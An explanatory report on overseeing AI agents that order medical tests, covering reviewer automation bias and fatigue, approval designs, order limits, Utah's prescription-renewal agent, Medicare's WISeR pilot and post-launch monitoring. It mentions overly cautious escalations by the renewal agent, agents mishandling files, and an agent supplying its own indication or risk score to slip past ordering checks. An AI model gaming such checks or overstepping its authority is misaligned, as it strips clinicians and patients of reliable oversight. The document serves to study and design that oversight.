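In Penda's tool, AI Consult, the AI reviews the clinician instead. It runs in the background of each visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can then ignore the advice.

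Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits in early 2025 to clinicians who did or did not have the tool. Physicians who rated a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. A key test was missing from 32.9% of notes with the tool and 36.5% without it. An unjustified test appeared in 15.8% of notes with the tool and 13.9% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The tool thus reduced underuse and may have slightly increased overuse. It also lengthened the median visit from 13.0 to 16.4 minutes. OpenAI, whose model runs the tool, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

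Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues later ran a larger test of outcomes, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They randomly assigned 103 Penda clinicians to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for clinician and clinic, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the margin of error runs from 45% lower to 8% higher.

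The tool made no clear difference to the orders the trial tracked. Among patients with a fever, 76% got antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it. Among patients at risk of diabetes, 5.1% had a test with the tool and 5.8% without it. The trial's outcomes did not include the total number of tests. Spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient with the tool, more than the $0.04 the model cost to run, but the researchers did this analysis after seeing the main results.

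The two studies' results conflict less than their headlines. Both found better notes, but neither found a significant improvement in patient outcomes. In the earlier study, 3.8% of patients with the tool and 4.3% without it said they weren't feeling better. The later study, a trial, was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures but could have missed a smaller benefit. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients get better with little treatment, which leaves little room for improvement.

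The studies also differed in how hard Penda pushed clinicians to use the tool. In the earlier study, managers coached clinicians and showed them how they ranked against colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. The trial added no such incentives. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of its red alerts and judged 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed 19.5% of it and partly followed another 57.3%. The panel thought the clinicians' choices were justified in 28% of cases, though it hadn't seen the patients either.

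Coaching of this kind would be risky for people who approve an agent's orders, because a reviewer whom managers praised for agreeing with the agent would soon approve everything. Penda's measure rewarded clinicians for resolving the AI's objections, which made sense because the objections were mostly sound.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output despite evidence against it. Sánchez describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

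Other experiments have found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments, wrong advice overturned a correct judgement 38 times (7%), and right advice corrected a wrong one 29 times. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent but seemed to make the resulting errors larger. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists worked with AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and its errors misled the pathologists in only 12.

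The range may be partly because some answers are easier for the reviewer to check than others. A pathologist can check the AI's answer against the tissue on the screen, but it is hard to verify from an agent's summary whether a patient needs a scan. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and the AI's explanations don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

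Training doesn't solve the problem either. In a trial reported by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Physicians whose version contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

There is little evidence for one plausible remedy, asking reviewers to form their own opinion before they see the AI's. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors saw the AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. Both groups did better than doctors with conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

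AI advice doesn't always sway doctors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' cases before they saw a specialist. The trial found no detectable change in the doctors' test ordering.

### Fatigue

Reviewers also get worse as requests pile up. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in Anthropic's comparison, as the technology site Hyrax reports it, testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic screening program blocked 89% of the same commands.

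The testers therefore let through 86% of what they should have stopped, close to the 85% in the worked example. Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it published the comparison to explain why it was making automatic screening the default. Programmers' habits also may not carry over to clinicians. Still, the comparison directly measured how people supervise an agent, and medicine has no such measurement.

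Approval requests can also contain too little information for a person to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request that reads only "CT angiogram, chest: approve?" has the same problem, because a doctor would need to see the estimated probability of a clot, the date of the last scan, and what each result would change.

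Penda also had to deal with alert fatigue. An early version of its tool raised a red alert for every gap in a patient's history. These alerts were reasonable but far too frequent, so the team set a more lenient threshold.

### Comparing the designs

A hospital can have someone approve each order, approve only the exceptions, or audit a sample afterwards, or it can require a stated reason. The table covers the same 100 queued orders as before, on the assumption that a careful reviewer approves 95% of useful orders and 50% of unneeded ones.

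| Design | Orders reviewed | Useful orders refused | Unneeded orders stopped | Unneeded share of orders that go through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| Hurried review of every order | 100 | 3 | 6 | 37% |
| Careful review of 30 random orders | 30 | 0.9 | 6 | 37% |
| Careful review of 30 flagged orders, 20 of them unneeded | 30 | 0.5 | 10 | 34% |
| Careful review of every order | 100 | 3 | 20 | 26% |

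Careful review of every order gives the best balance between stopping unneeded orders and allowing useful ones, but judging by Anthropic's figures, few people could keep it up. Thirty reviews of six minutes take slightly less time than a hundred of two minutes. In this example, the longer reviews stop at least as many unneeded orders and refuse fewer useful ones, even if the hospital picks the thirty orders at random.

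Approval by exception depends on flagging the right orders. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft's argument that agents should pass only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a human. That rule can miss many unneeded orders that are cheap and routine, such as an ECG before cataract surgery, because they wouldn't count as high-impact. The flags should also cover orders for patients whose risk is near or below the test threshold and orders for services on a list of low-value care. Software outside the agent should apply the flags, because an agent that wrongly rates a test as worthwhile won't flag it as uncertain.

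A doctor could instead approve the plan for a whole work-up rather than each order in it. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. This is only weak evidence that people read plans more carefully, because plans and single commands also differ in other ways. But a doctor who sees the whole plan can ask whether the patient needs any of it, which is hard to do when approving one blood test at a time.

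Auditing a sample of orders afterwards can't protect the patients in the sample, so it suits orders that each do little harm, where refusing one would save less than the reviewer's time is worth. If an auditor checks 100 orders and finds 40 unneeded, the true rate is probably between 30% and 50%, which is precise enough to show that someone should raise the agent's threshold for ordering.

Requiring the agent to give a reason helps only if the reason contains facts that someone can check, because a language model can write a fluent justification for almost any test. Requiring a reason from the reviewer can backfire, as the Nigerian error reports suggest. Reviewers will approve orders if they have to write a paragraph to refuse but can approve with a click. The form should ask for a few words whether the reviewer approves or refuses, or only when the reviewer approves a flagged order.

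A hospital can test its reviewers whichever design it chooses. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether people catch them. A hospital could add fictitious unneeded orders to the queue, with software that cancels any that a reviewer approves. It should plant some useful orders too, because a reviewer who refuses everything would catch every error. It can then put the approval rates for unneeded and useful orders into the formula above. If the rates are nearly equal, the review isn't filtering out unneeded orders, and the hospital needs better-informed reviewers, fewer requests or hard limits on what the agent may order.

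The same paper recommends that no one approve an output they benefit from. In a hospital that earns a fee for each scan, this rules out a reviewer whose department's income depends on the scanner.

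## Limiting what the agent may order

If reviewers approve nearly everything, a hospital can have its ordering software enforce limits before any order goes out. Hospitals and insurers have tried many such measures on doctors, and nearly all the trial evidence is about people rather than AI agents. Newer evidence comes from two US programmes. In Utah, an AI agent renews prescriptions under limits that loosen in stages. In six other states, AI helps decide which orders from doctors Medicare will pay for.

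### What has worked on doctors

Publishing a list of services to avoid does little by itself. In the Choosing Wisely campaign, which began in 2012, US medical societies named tests and treatments that doctors and patients should question. *Early Trends Among Seven Recommendations From the Choosing Wisely Campaign* (Rosenberg et al., 2015) tracked seven of these services in insurance claims. The share of patients with uncomplicated headache who had scans fell from 14.9% to 13.4%, and the share of people without heart disease who had heart imaging fell from 10.8% to 9.7%. Two of the seven services became more common. The study had no comparison group, so the declines may have had other causes.

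Showing doctors prices also does little to reduce ordering. In *Effect of a Price Transparency Intervention in the Electronic Health Record*, Sedrak and colleagues (2017) displayed Medicare fees beside a randomly chosen set of laboratory tests at three Philadelphia hospitals. Overall, doctors ordered about as many of those tests as before.

Changing the default works better. Sharma and colleagues (*JAMA Oncology*, 2019) tested this in a trial of radiotherapy given to relieve symptoms, where a scan before every session is usually unnecessary. They set the order form to "no daily imaging", and doctors could switch it back. Daily imaging took place in 68% of treatment courses under the old form and 32% under the new one.

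Decision support, which warns a doctor when an order doesn't fit the guidelines, has a smaller effect. In a randomized trial of 3,511 clinicians, the warnings cut the targeted scans by about 6% (Doyle et al., 2019, *Clinical Decision Support for High-Cost Imaging*).

Doctors respond more strongly to measures that let colleagues see what they do. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (Meeker et al., 2016) tested two such measures on antibiotics prescribed for infections they don't help. Some doctors had to type a justification for the prescription, which appeared in the patient's record. Others got a monthly email comparing them with the best performers. Linder and colleagues (2017) checked prescribing at the same practices a year after the measures stopped.

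| Group | Prescribing rate at the start | After 18 months | A year after the measures stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 6.3% |
| Neither | 24.1% | 13.1% | 11.8% |

The effect of written justification had mostly faded by then, while peer comparison held up fairly well.

Hard stops, which the doctor can't simply click past, greatly reduce simple errors. *Reducing Duplicate Testing* (Procop et al., 2015) found that a hard stop prevented 92% of the duplicate laboratory orders it caught, compared with 43% for an alert that doctors could override.

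But a hard stop can delay treatment that a patient needs. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested one that blocked doctors from prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely. Doctors dropped the second drug after 57% of the blocks, compared with 14% of ordinary warnings. The researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed needed treatment for four patients.

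Prior authorisation by an insurer can work when its target is narrow. Medicare tried it on scheduled, non-emergency ambulance rides, many of which took kidney patients to dialysis, and spending on the rides fell by about three quarters. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, notes in *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) that an evaluation found no increase in emergency care, hospital stays or deaths. Other uses have gone much less smoothly, including Medicare's AI pilot, discussed below.

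### Controls for an agent

Most of these measures have a counterpart for software, though the software version should usually be stricter.

| Measure for doctors | Control for an agent | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of services to avoid | Permitted list | The agent may order 40 named tests and nothing else | A patient needs the forty-first |
| Decision support | Required indication | No CT scan of the head without a listed reason in the chart | The chart is incomplete, or the agent supplies the reason itself |
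| Hard stop | Cap per patient and per day | One troponin series per visit | The cap is reached on a busy day |
| Changed default | Expiry on repeat orders | A daily blood count ends after three days | A needed drug runs out |
| Price display | Budget | $400 per work-up before a doctor must agree | The money runs out before the decisive test |
| Prior authorisation | Higher bar for invasive or irreversible orders | A doctor must sign for every biopsy | Patients wait |

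A list of permitted services is safer than a list of forbidden ones because it also blocks orders nobody thought to forbid. An agent like MIRA has far too many options for a committee to review one by one.

The required indication should come from facts in the record, not from a reason the agent writes. Software can often match a reason to a guideline. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (Chendeb El Rai, Far and colleagues, 2026) describes an American College of Radiology tool that put the right guideline among its top three results for 98% of simple queries and 86% of real requests. In a deployment covering 266,029 outpatient imaging orders, which the paper also describes, AI analysis raised the share of orders with an appropriateness score from 30% to 52%, leaving nearly half without one. A hospital must decide how to handle orders the software can't score. Letting them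 through could leave nearly half of all orders unchecked, but many patients will miss scans they need if the software blocks them. Sending these orders to a clinician is the sensible default, but the hospital should count them first to see whether it has enough clinicians.

Repeat tests and repeat drugs need different expiry rules. An order for a daily blood count can lapse, because a doctor who still wants it will notice. If an order for a blood thinner lapses unnoticed, the patient could die, so the software should alert a named clinician several days before the last dose.

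For an agent, a budget probably works better than a displayed price. Most models in the chest-pain simulation spent heavily even when shown the running bill, while a budget roughly halved spending in Microsoft's simulation with little loss of accuracy. The budget should be set per patient, because a monthly budget for the whole department would penalise people who fall ill late in the month.

Orders that are hard to undo need more safeguards than a higher penalty for ordering. In principle, the test threshold already allows for the harm of a biopsy or an operation, but the estimate of that harm may be wrong, and the hospital can't reverse the procedure by cancelling the order.

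Peer comparison works because doctors care what their colleagues think of them, and it has no obvious counterpart for agents. A developer who rewarded an agent for matching the average doctor would copy the average doctor's overuse. Written justification has the same problem, since writing a paragraph takes the agent no effort and causes it no embarrassment. Both measures could still work for the clinicians who supervise agents.

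### Utah's prescription agent

Since January 2026, an agent built by Doctronic has renewed prescriptions for people in Utah. State and federal laws don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it wouldn't intervene (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026). The patient pays $4 and answers questions about their health. The agent confirms the existing prescription in a national pharmacy database, then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the patient to a Doctronic doctor (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

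The programme uses several of the controls above. The permitted list has about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. It excludes pain drugs, ADHD drugs and injections, as Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports. The agent may not handle controlled substances, change a treatment plan or start a new prescription, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. Each renewal lasts 30, 60 or 90 days.

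The agent's authority is meant to grow in three stages. Physicians first review each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, then review renewals afterwards, and finally check only a sample. Published accounts differ on the numbers. Healthesystems describes advance review for the first 250 patients and review afterwards for the next 1,000. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) applies those numbers to each group of medicines, while Fortune (2026) reports that 10% of cases are checked after the first 250 in each group. The difference matters because 250 patients spread over 190 drugs would leave some drugs with no reviewed cases.

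Even 250 reviews per group can't rule out uncommon errors. If physicians found no dangerous renewal among 250, the true rate could still be about 1.2%. Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of people might use the system in its first year. A rate of 1.2% would mean 240 dangerous renewals in 20,000.

The early results are fairly good but hard to interpret. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives figures for the first five months, when Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved 97% of the recommendations. The second review could only raise the agreement rate, because nobody rechecked the renewals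 that the first physician had approved. The physicians also relied on information that the agent had gathered.

The agent passed the other 28% of cases to a physician, and reviewers called 31% of these escalations overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a founder, said the company can "tune the system" to approve more, which would address about nine needless escalations per 100 requests. But the first physicians had already questioned six or seven of every 100 as too lenient, and a looser setting would probably add to those. After any such change, the count of reviewed cases should restart from zero.

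By the end of September, the agent had completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, according to data that journalists obtained and Nonalgorithmic summarises. In 13 renewals, two physicians had both disagreed with the agent on safety grounds. If all 13 were completed, they make up more than 2% of completed requests. Doctronic says there have been no adverse events, and ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the results for the state.

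In April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the programme and complained that the board had learned of it only after the launch. State officials replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation, and have since set up a joint working group with the board.

The most serious objection is that the agent may not have access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. Jaiswal and colleagues, writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, found no public sign that it does. Some drugs on the list, including levothyroxine for the thyroid and sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure, require regular blood tests. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the licensing board, said that patients' circumstances have often changed when they come back after six months.

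Renewing prescriptions this way could also lead to overuse. When a prescription expires, a doctor has a chance to ask whether the patient still needs the drug, and a one-minute renewal can remove that chance. The published results show how often physicians agreed with the agent, but not how many patients should have stopped or changed their medicine.

Success with renewals would be little evidence that the agent is ready for wider authority. The founders hope to add new prescriptions in low-risk cases, such as antibiotics, and Oskowitz told the Inquirer that ordering tests could follow. With a renewal, a clinician has already decided that the patient should have the drug, but the agent would have to decide for itself whether to order a new antibiotic or a blood test. Each new kind of order should therefore start again at the first stage.

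### WISeR and the opposite failure

A system that limits orders can also refuse too many of them. Medicare's Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) pilot started in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run through 2031. It covers 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. Doctors must request approval in advance or face a review before Medicare pays. Private companies use AI to screen the requests. The AI may approve a request, but a clinician must review every denial, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*.

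The government has a reasonable case. CMS cites an estimate that a quarter of US health spending is waste. It chose services with evidence of fraud or low value, and excluded any where a delay would put patients at substantial risk. KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026) reports that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes had risen by nearly 700% in two years. Private Medicare plans already use AI for this work, and some told CMS that clear cases get approval almost instantly. However, KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* points out that much of the growth in skin-substitute spending comes from higher prices, which prior authorisation doesn't lower.

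The trouble lies in how the companies earn their money. CMS's *WISeR Model Participant Guide* sets the payment for each denial that stands:

payment = average Medicare spending on the service × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The discount is the share of claims for that service that Medicare was already refusing in 2025. The quality multiplier is 100% for a company with a good score, 95% for a middling one and 90% for the worst. Suppose a service costs Medicare $5,000 and the discount is 4%. A company then earns $1,200 for a denial, or $1,080 if it has the worst quality score, and nothing for an approval.

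A company loses the payment if the doctor resubmits the request successfully within 120 days or wins an appeal. How much this deters wrongful denials depends on how many doctors and patients persist. Pain News Network's *Medicare Pilot Program Will Use AI* cites Center for Medicare Advocacy figures for private Medicare plans in 2023, when about 12% of denials led to an appeal and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. At those rates, about 90% of denials would stand. WISeR allows unlimited resubmissions at the company's expense, which should strengthen the deterrent.

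An invented comparison shows how weak the deterrent could be. Two companies each review 100 requests, of which 20 are for unneeded care.

| | Careful company | Aggressive company |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded care denied | 18 | 18 |
| Needed care denied | 2 | 32 |
| Denials later reversed | 1 | 16 |
| Quality multiplier | 100% | 90% |
| Payment | $22,800 | $36,720 |

The aggressive company stops no more waste than the careful one, has half of its wrongful denials overturned and gets the worst quality score, yet it earns 61% more. CMS can also audit companies, withhold their pay or remove them from the pilot, but the payment formula rewards the behavior those safeguards are meant to prevent.

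Reports from the first months describe many denials and long waits. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS to obtain the pilot's records, which show that two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in three months. One of them, Virtix Health, denied more requests than it approved. By comparison, private Medicare plans fully or partly approved over 92% of requests in 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. The gap doesn't prove that the denials were wrong, because CMS chose these services for suspected waste and doctors were still learning what to submit.

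Companies were supposed to answer requests within three days, but one request waited 83 days. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes warning letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies. One company had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, and another had sent no decision letters. The companies mostly blamed the rushed start. Cantwell's *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement* reports a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, where procedures that used to take about two weeks now took four to eight. Cantwell is a Democratic senator who opposes the pilot, but the figures come from the state's hospital association.

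Virtix, which handles Washington, reports in *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* that its average turnaround fell from almost nine days to about half a day by the eleventh week. But the University of Washington's hospitals were still reporting 15–20 days in late April. Both could be true if Virtix times each submission separately and the hospitals count the days until they get a usable answer.

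A 78-year-old man in Washington with severe back pain couldn't drive or leave home until Virtix's denial was reversed, more than seven weeks after the first request. A New Jersey physician told KFF Health News that one patient had gone to hospital for more expensive care by the time approval came. An Oklahoma radiologist recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, but the denial still cited numbness. Doctors suspect AI errors in such cases, though the company that handles Oklahoma says it hasn't heard of any. Hanson notes that CMS's letters don't establish that patients lost necessary care. CMS plans to track hospital stays and deaths, which would be much better evidence.

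The pilot also had the opposite failure. Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, told CMS before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request until the software was. Anyone who sets limits for an agent should decide in advance what happens when the checking software fails or is slow. Most requests should go to a named clinician if the software hasn't answered within a few hours, and urgent orders shouldn't wait.

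Fewer orders are as much a proxy for good care as more detections. Scoring an agent on detections leaves out the harm of needless tests, and paying per denial largely leaves out the harm of refusing needed ones. A hospital that rewarded its agent, or the agent's supplier, for cutting the number of scans would repeat WISeR's mistake of paying for denials. It would do better to have independent clinicians judge a random sample of placed and refused orders, and to give equal credit for correct orders and correct refusals.

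### A limit for one scan

Suppose an emergency department's agent can order a CT angiogram to look for a clot in the lung. Without limits it orders 20 a day, or 1,000 in 50 days. The hospital adds three rules:

- The agent may place the order itself only if the patient has a high score on a standard checklist for clots or a raised D-dimer.
- It may not repeat the scan within 30 days unless the chart records new symptoms.
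- After 20 scans in a day, further orders go to a doctor.

A doctor can override any of these rules, and they don't apply to a patient who is collapsing. The numbers below are invented.

| Patients the agent would scan | Scans | Clots found | Under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High checklist score | 150 | 45 | Allowed |
| Lower score, raised D-dimer | 350 | 42 | Allowed |
| Lower score, normal D-dimer | 400 | 2 | Blocked |
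| Repeat scan, no new symptoms | 100 | 1 | Blocked |

The limit prevents 500 scans. If 4% of scans on people without a clot wrongly show one, the limit also keeps about 20 people from taking blood thinners they don't need. With the limit, the agent would miss 3 of the 90 clots unless a doctor stepped in.

With the values from the earlier worked example (100 points for a detection, 5 for a false alarm and 0.5 for each test), the limit saves about 350 points and loses 300. The net gain comes entirely from blocking scans after a normal D-dimer, which saves about 280 points and loses 200. Blocking repeat scans saves about 70 and loses 100, so it does slightly more harm than good, even though it looks like the more sensible rule. Because a CT scan involves radiation, a penalty of 0.5 points may be too low. At 1 point per scan, both blocks would be worthwhile. Until the hospital has better figures,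 it should let the software block only scans after a normal D-dimer and send requests for repeat scans to a doctor.

The daily cap of 20 scans has a different purpose, which is to expose a malfunction. The agent now orders about ten scans a day, and if patients arrive independently of one another, chance alone would take it past 20 about once every two years. A cap of 15 would block scans on about 18 days a year, and the patients affected would be those who arrived late in the day, however ill they were. If a faulty update doubled the agent's average to 20 a day, the cap of 20 would block scans on about 44% of days, so someone would probably notice within the week.

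None of the rules prevents the agent from overusing the D-dimer instead. If it tested another 1,000 people who had almost no chance of a clot, and a third had a raised level, 333 of them would qualify for a scan, which would cancel most of the saving. The D-dimer needs its own required indication, such as sudden breathlessness or chest pain on breathing in. The software should also calculate the checklist score from the chart, because an agent that supplies its own score can make any patient qualify.

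## Watching for a rise in unneeded orders after launch

Limits block the orders that someone thought to forbid, but an agent can still place more and more of the orders they allow, even if nobody intends it to. Few suppliers plan to look for this. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after launch. Little has been published on monitoring ordering agents, so the evidence here comes from prediction models, AI advice to clinicians and orders placed by people.

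### Why ordering drifts

A supplier may replace the model inside an agent to make it faster or cheaper, and the new model may order scans more readily. The patients can also change. If a hospital opens a walk-in clinic, the agent will see healthier people with the same complaints as before. An agent that orders mainly by complaint will keep testing at the same rate, and fewer of its tests will find anything.

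Paying hospitals by volume can increase ordering through a series of small decisions. Suppose a hospital earns $200 from each scan and its agent orders 20 a day. A new setting that increases orders by 5% would bring in another $73,000 a year.

Some suppliers advertise this effect. *Selling Sickness or Helping Patients in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Moezzi and Hofmann, 2026) examined the marketing of four companies whose AI reads dental images. Pearl AI claimed that its software increased patients' acceptance of crowns by 34%, and Overjet claimed an average return of 18 times the investment. None of the four mentioned overtreatment or the risk that a model's performance drifts. The study did not examine patients, so some of the extra crowns may have been needed. Still, a hospital would be wise to pay its supplier a flat fee instead of a fee per order, and to prevent anyone who earns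 from the orders from changing the agent's settings.

### Learning only from the patients who had the test

A hospital usually knows whether a patient had a disease only if somebody tested for it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it can mislead an agent into ordering too many tests or too few.

Suppose 1,000 patients have the same complaint and 10 of them have the disease. Doctors test the 100 who look most unwell and find 6 cases. The other 4 are among the 900 untested patients, whose risk is about 0.4%. An agent that learns only from tested patients, and has no data on what worried the doctors, will estimate everyone's risk at 6% and test all 1,000. If it learns from all the records and treats untested patients as healthy, it will estimate the risk at 0.6%. That is below the 1.05% threshold in the earlier worked example, so the agent will test nobody.

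Once the agent places the orders, its choices determine which diagnoses it can learn from later. Suppose 4% of men and 4% of women have a disease, but the agent tests 80% of the men and 20% of the women. Among 500 men and 500 women, the records will show 16 cases in men and four in women. If the developer retrains the agent on these records and counts untested patients as healthy, the agent will estimate the women's risk at 0.8% and stop testing them. The next year's records will show no cases in women, which will seem to confirm the estimate.

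Selective labels can reverse a ranking of patients by risk. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three AI models to predict from an ECG which patients would have a stent or bypass operation. The training data came only from patients whose doctors had sent them for cardiac catheterisation. Among such patients, the models scored a patient who had the procedure higher than one who didn't 74–77% of the time. The researchers then tested the models on emergency patients who had neither a catheterisation nor a stress test. Among these patients, the models scored a patient who had a major heart event within 30 days higher than one who didn't only 38–48% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

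This is probably because doctors seldom order a catheterisation for someone with a normal ECG unless something else worries them, such as symptoms or a blood test. A normal ECG can therefore be associated with disease among catheterised patients, and the model learns to treat it as a warning sign.

The effect was strongest in a model trained to predict unstable angina, a dangerous shortage of blood to the heart that may not show on an ECG. Among untested patients, 34.3% of those in the lowest-scoring tenth had a major heart event, compared with 5.7% of those in the highest-scoring tenth. The reversal probably wasn't caused by the model being trained on data from patients in China and then applied to untested patients in the United States, because models trained on the same Chinese data to predict heart attacks ranked the untested patients correctly 68–71% of the time. Heart events are an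 imperfect sign of missed disease, since they can have other causes.

In a simulation, Schubert and colleagues corrected the ranking by weighting patients according to their true chance of being tested, but weights based only on the data available to the model did not correct it. Hospitals don't know the true chance when doctors choose whom to test, but they know it when they randomize whether a test is ordered.

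### Five measures to read together

No single measure can distinguish a better agent from one that has started to order too much or too little.

| Measure | Definition | How it misleads alone |
|---|---|---|
| Orders per comparable patient | Orders divided by patients with the same complaint and similar risk | It falls when the agent skips needed tests |
| Yield | Share of orders that find what the agent was looking for | It rises when the agent stops testing hard cases or finds more harmless disease |
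| Changed management | Share of results that altered the patient's care | It rises when doctors treat harmless findings, and gives no credit for useful reassurance that a plan is right |
| Downstream services | Later tests, visits and procedures per order, beyond those of similar untested patients | It falls when nobody follows up dangerous results |
| Missed disease | Untested patients who turn out within, say, 30 days to have had the disease | It falls when the agent tests everyone, and omits patients who go to another hospital |

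Suppose an agent orders 1,000 scans a month. Of these, 200 are for patients with obvious signs of disease and find 60 cases, and 800 are for patients with less clear signs and find another 60, so the yield is 12%. If the agent stops scanning half of the patients with less clear signs, it will order 600 scans and find 90 cases. The yield rises to 15% and spending falls by 40%, so a manager might think the agent has improved. But 30 patients a month now go undiagnosed, which the manager would discover only by tracking missed disease.

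The clearest sign of overuse is that orders per comparable patient rise while a smaller share of them find disease and missed disease does not fall. Software outside the agent should decide which patients are comparable, because an agent that rated its own patients' risk could rate it too high and make extra scans look justified.

### How well billing claims identify low-value care

Hospitals and insurers can also estimate overuse by applying automatic rules to billing claims. A rule might flag every scan for back pain unless the claims contain a code for a warning sign, such as cancer. These rules cover only services that experts agree are usually low-value, and they were written for orders placed by people.

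The rules match chart review only moderately well. Angiolillo, Rosenbloom and colleagues (2019) tested a set of them in *Maintaining automated measurement of Choosing Wisely adherence*. The rules' median sensitivity was 80% and their median specificity 88%, according to *Trends in Low-Value Health Service Use and Spending in the US Medicare*. If 10% of an agent's scans were low-value, a rule this accurate would flag 18.8% of all its scans, and more than half of the flags would be wrong. If the true share then rose to 15%, the flagged share would rise to only 22.2%. The rule would still overstate overuse, but it would show an increase of 3.4 percentage points instead of 5.

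The errors also differ between services. *Measuring Overuse With Electronic Health Records Data* (Isaac et al., 2018) reviewed charts that an automatic search had flagged at a large Massachusetts medical group. Reviewers found a justification that the search had missed for 3% of the flagged bone density scans in women under 65, but for 29% of the flagged Pap smears after a hysterectomy. The search also flagged 92% of sinusitis patients as having received an unneeded scan or antibiotic. The researchers suspect the rate was this high because doctors mostly recorded the diagnosis when they treated it, which is another case of selective labels.

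A change in diagnosis codes can make care appear to change when it hasn't. The US Veterans Health Administration had a rule for spotting unneeded screening colonoscopies, with a sensitivity of 20% and a specificity of 97%. After the country changed its diagnosis codes, *Development and validation of a new ICD-10-based screening colonoscopy overuse measure* (Adams, 2022) reported that an updated rule had a sensitivity of 46% and a specificity of 99%. If true overuse had stayed at 20%, changing the rule would have raised the share of screening colonoscopies flagged as unneeded from 6.4% to 10%.

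Adams also estimates that only 33% of the procedures flagged by the new rule were overuse, which is hard to reconcile with a specificity of 99%. If 8% of colonoscopies were overuse, the rule's sensitivity and specificity would imply that about 80% of the flagged procedures were overuse. A hospital that uses the rule should check a sample of its own flags.

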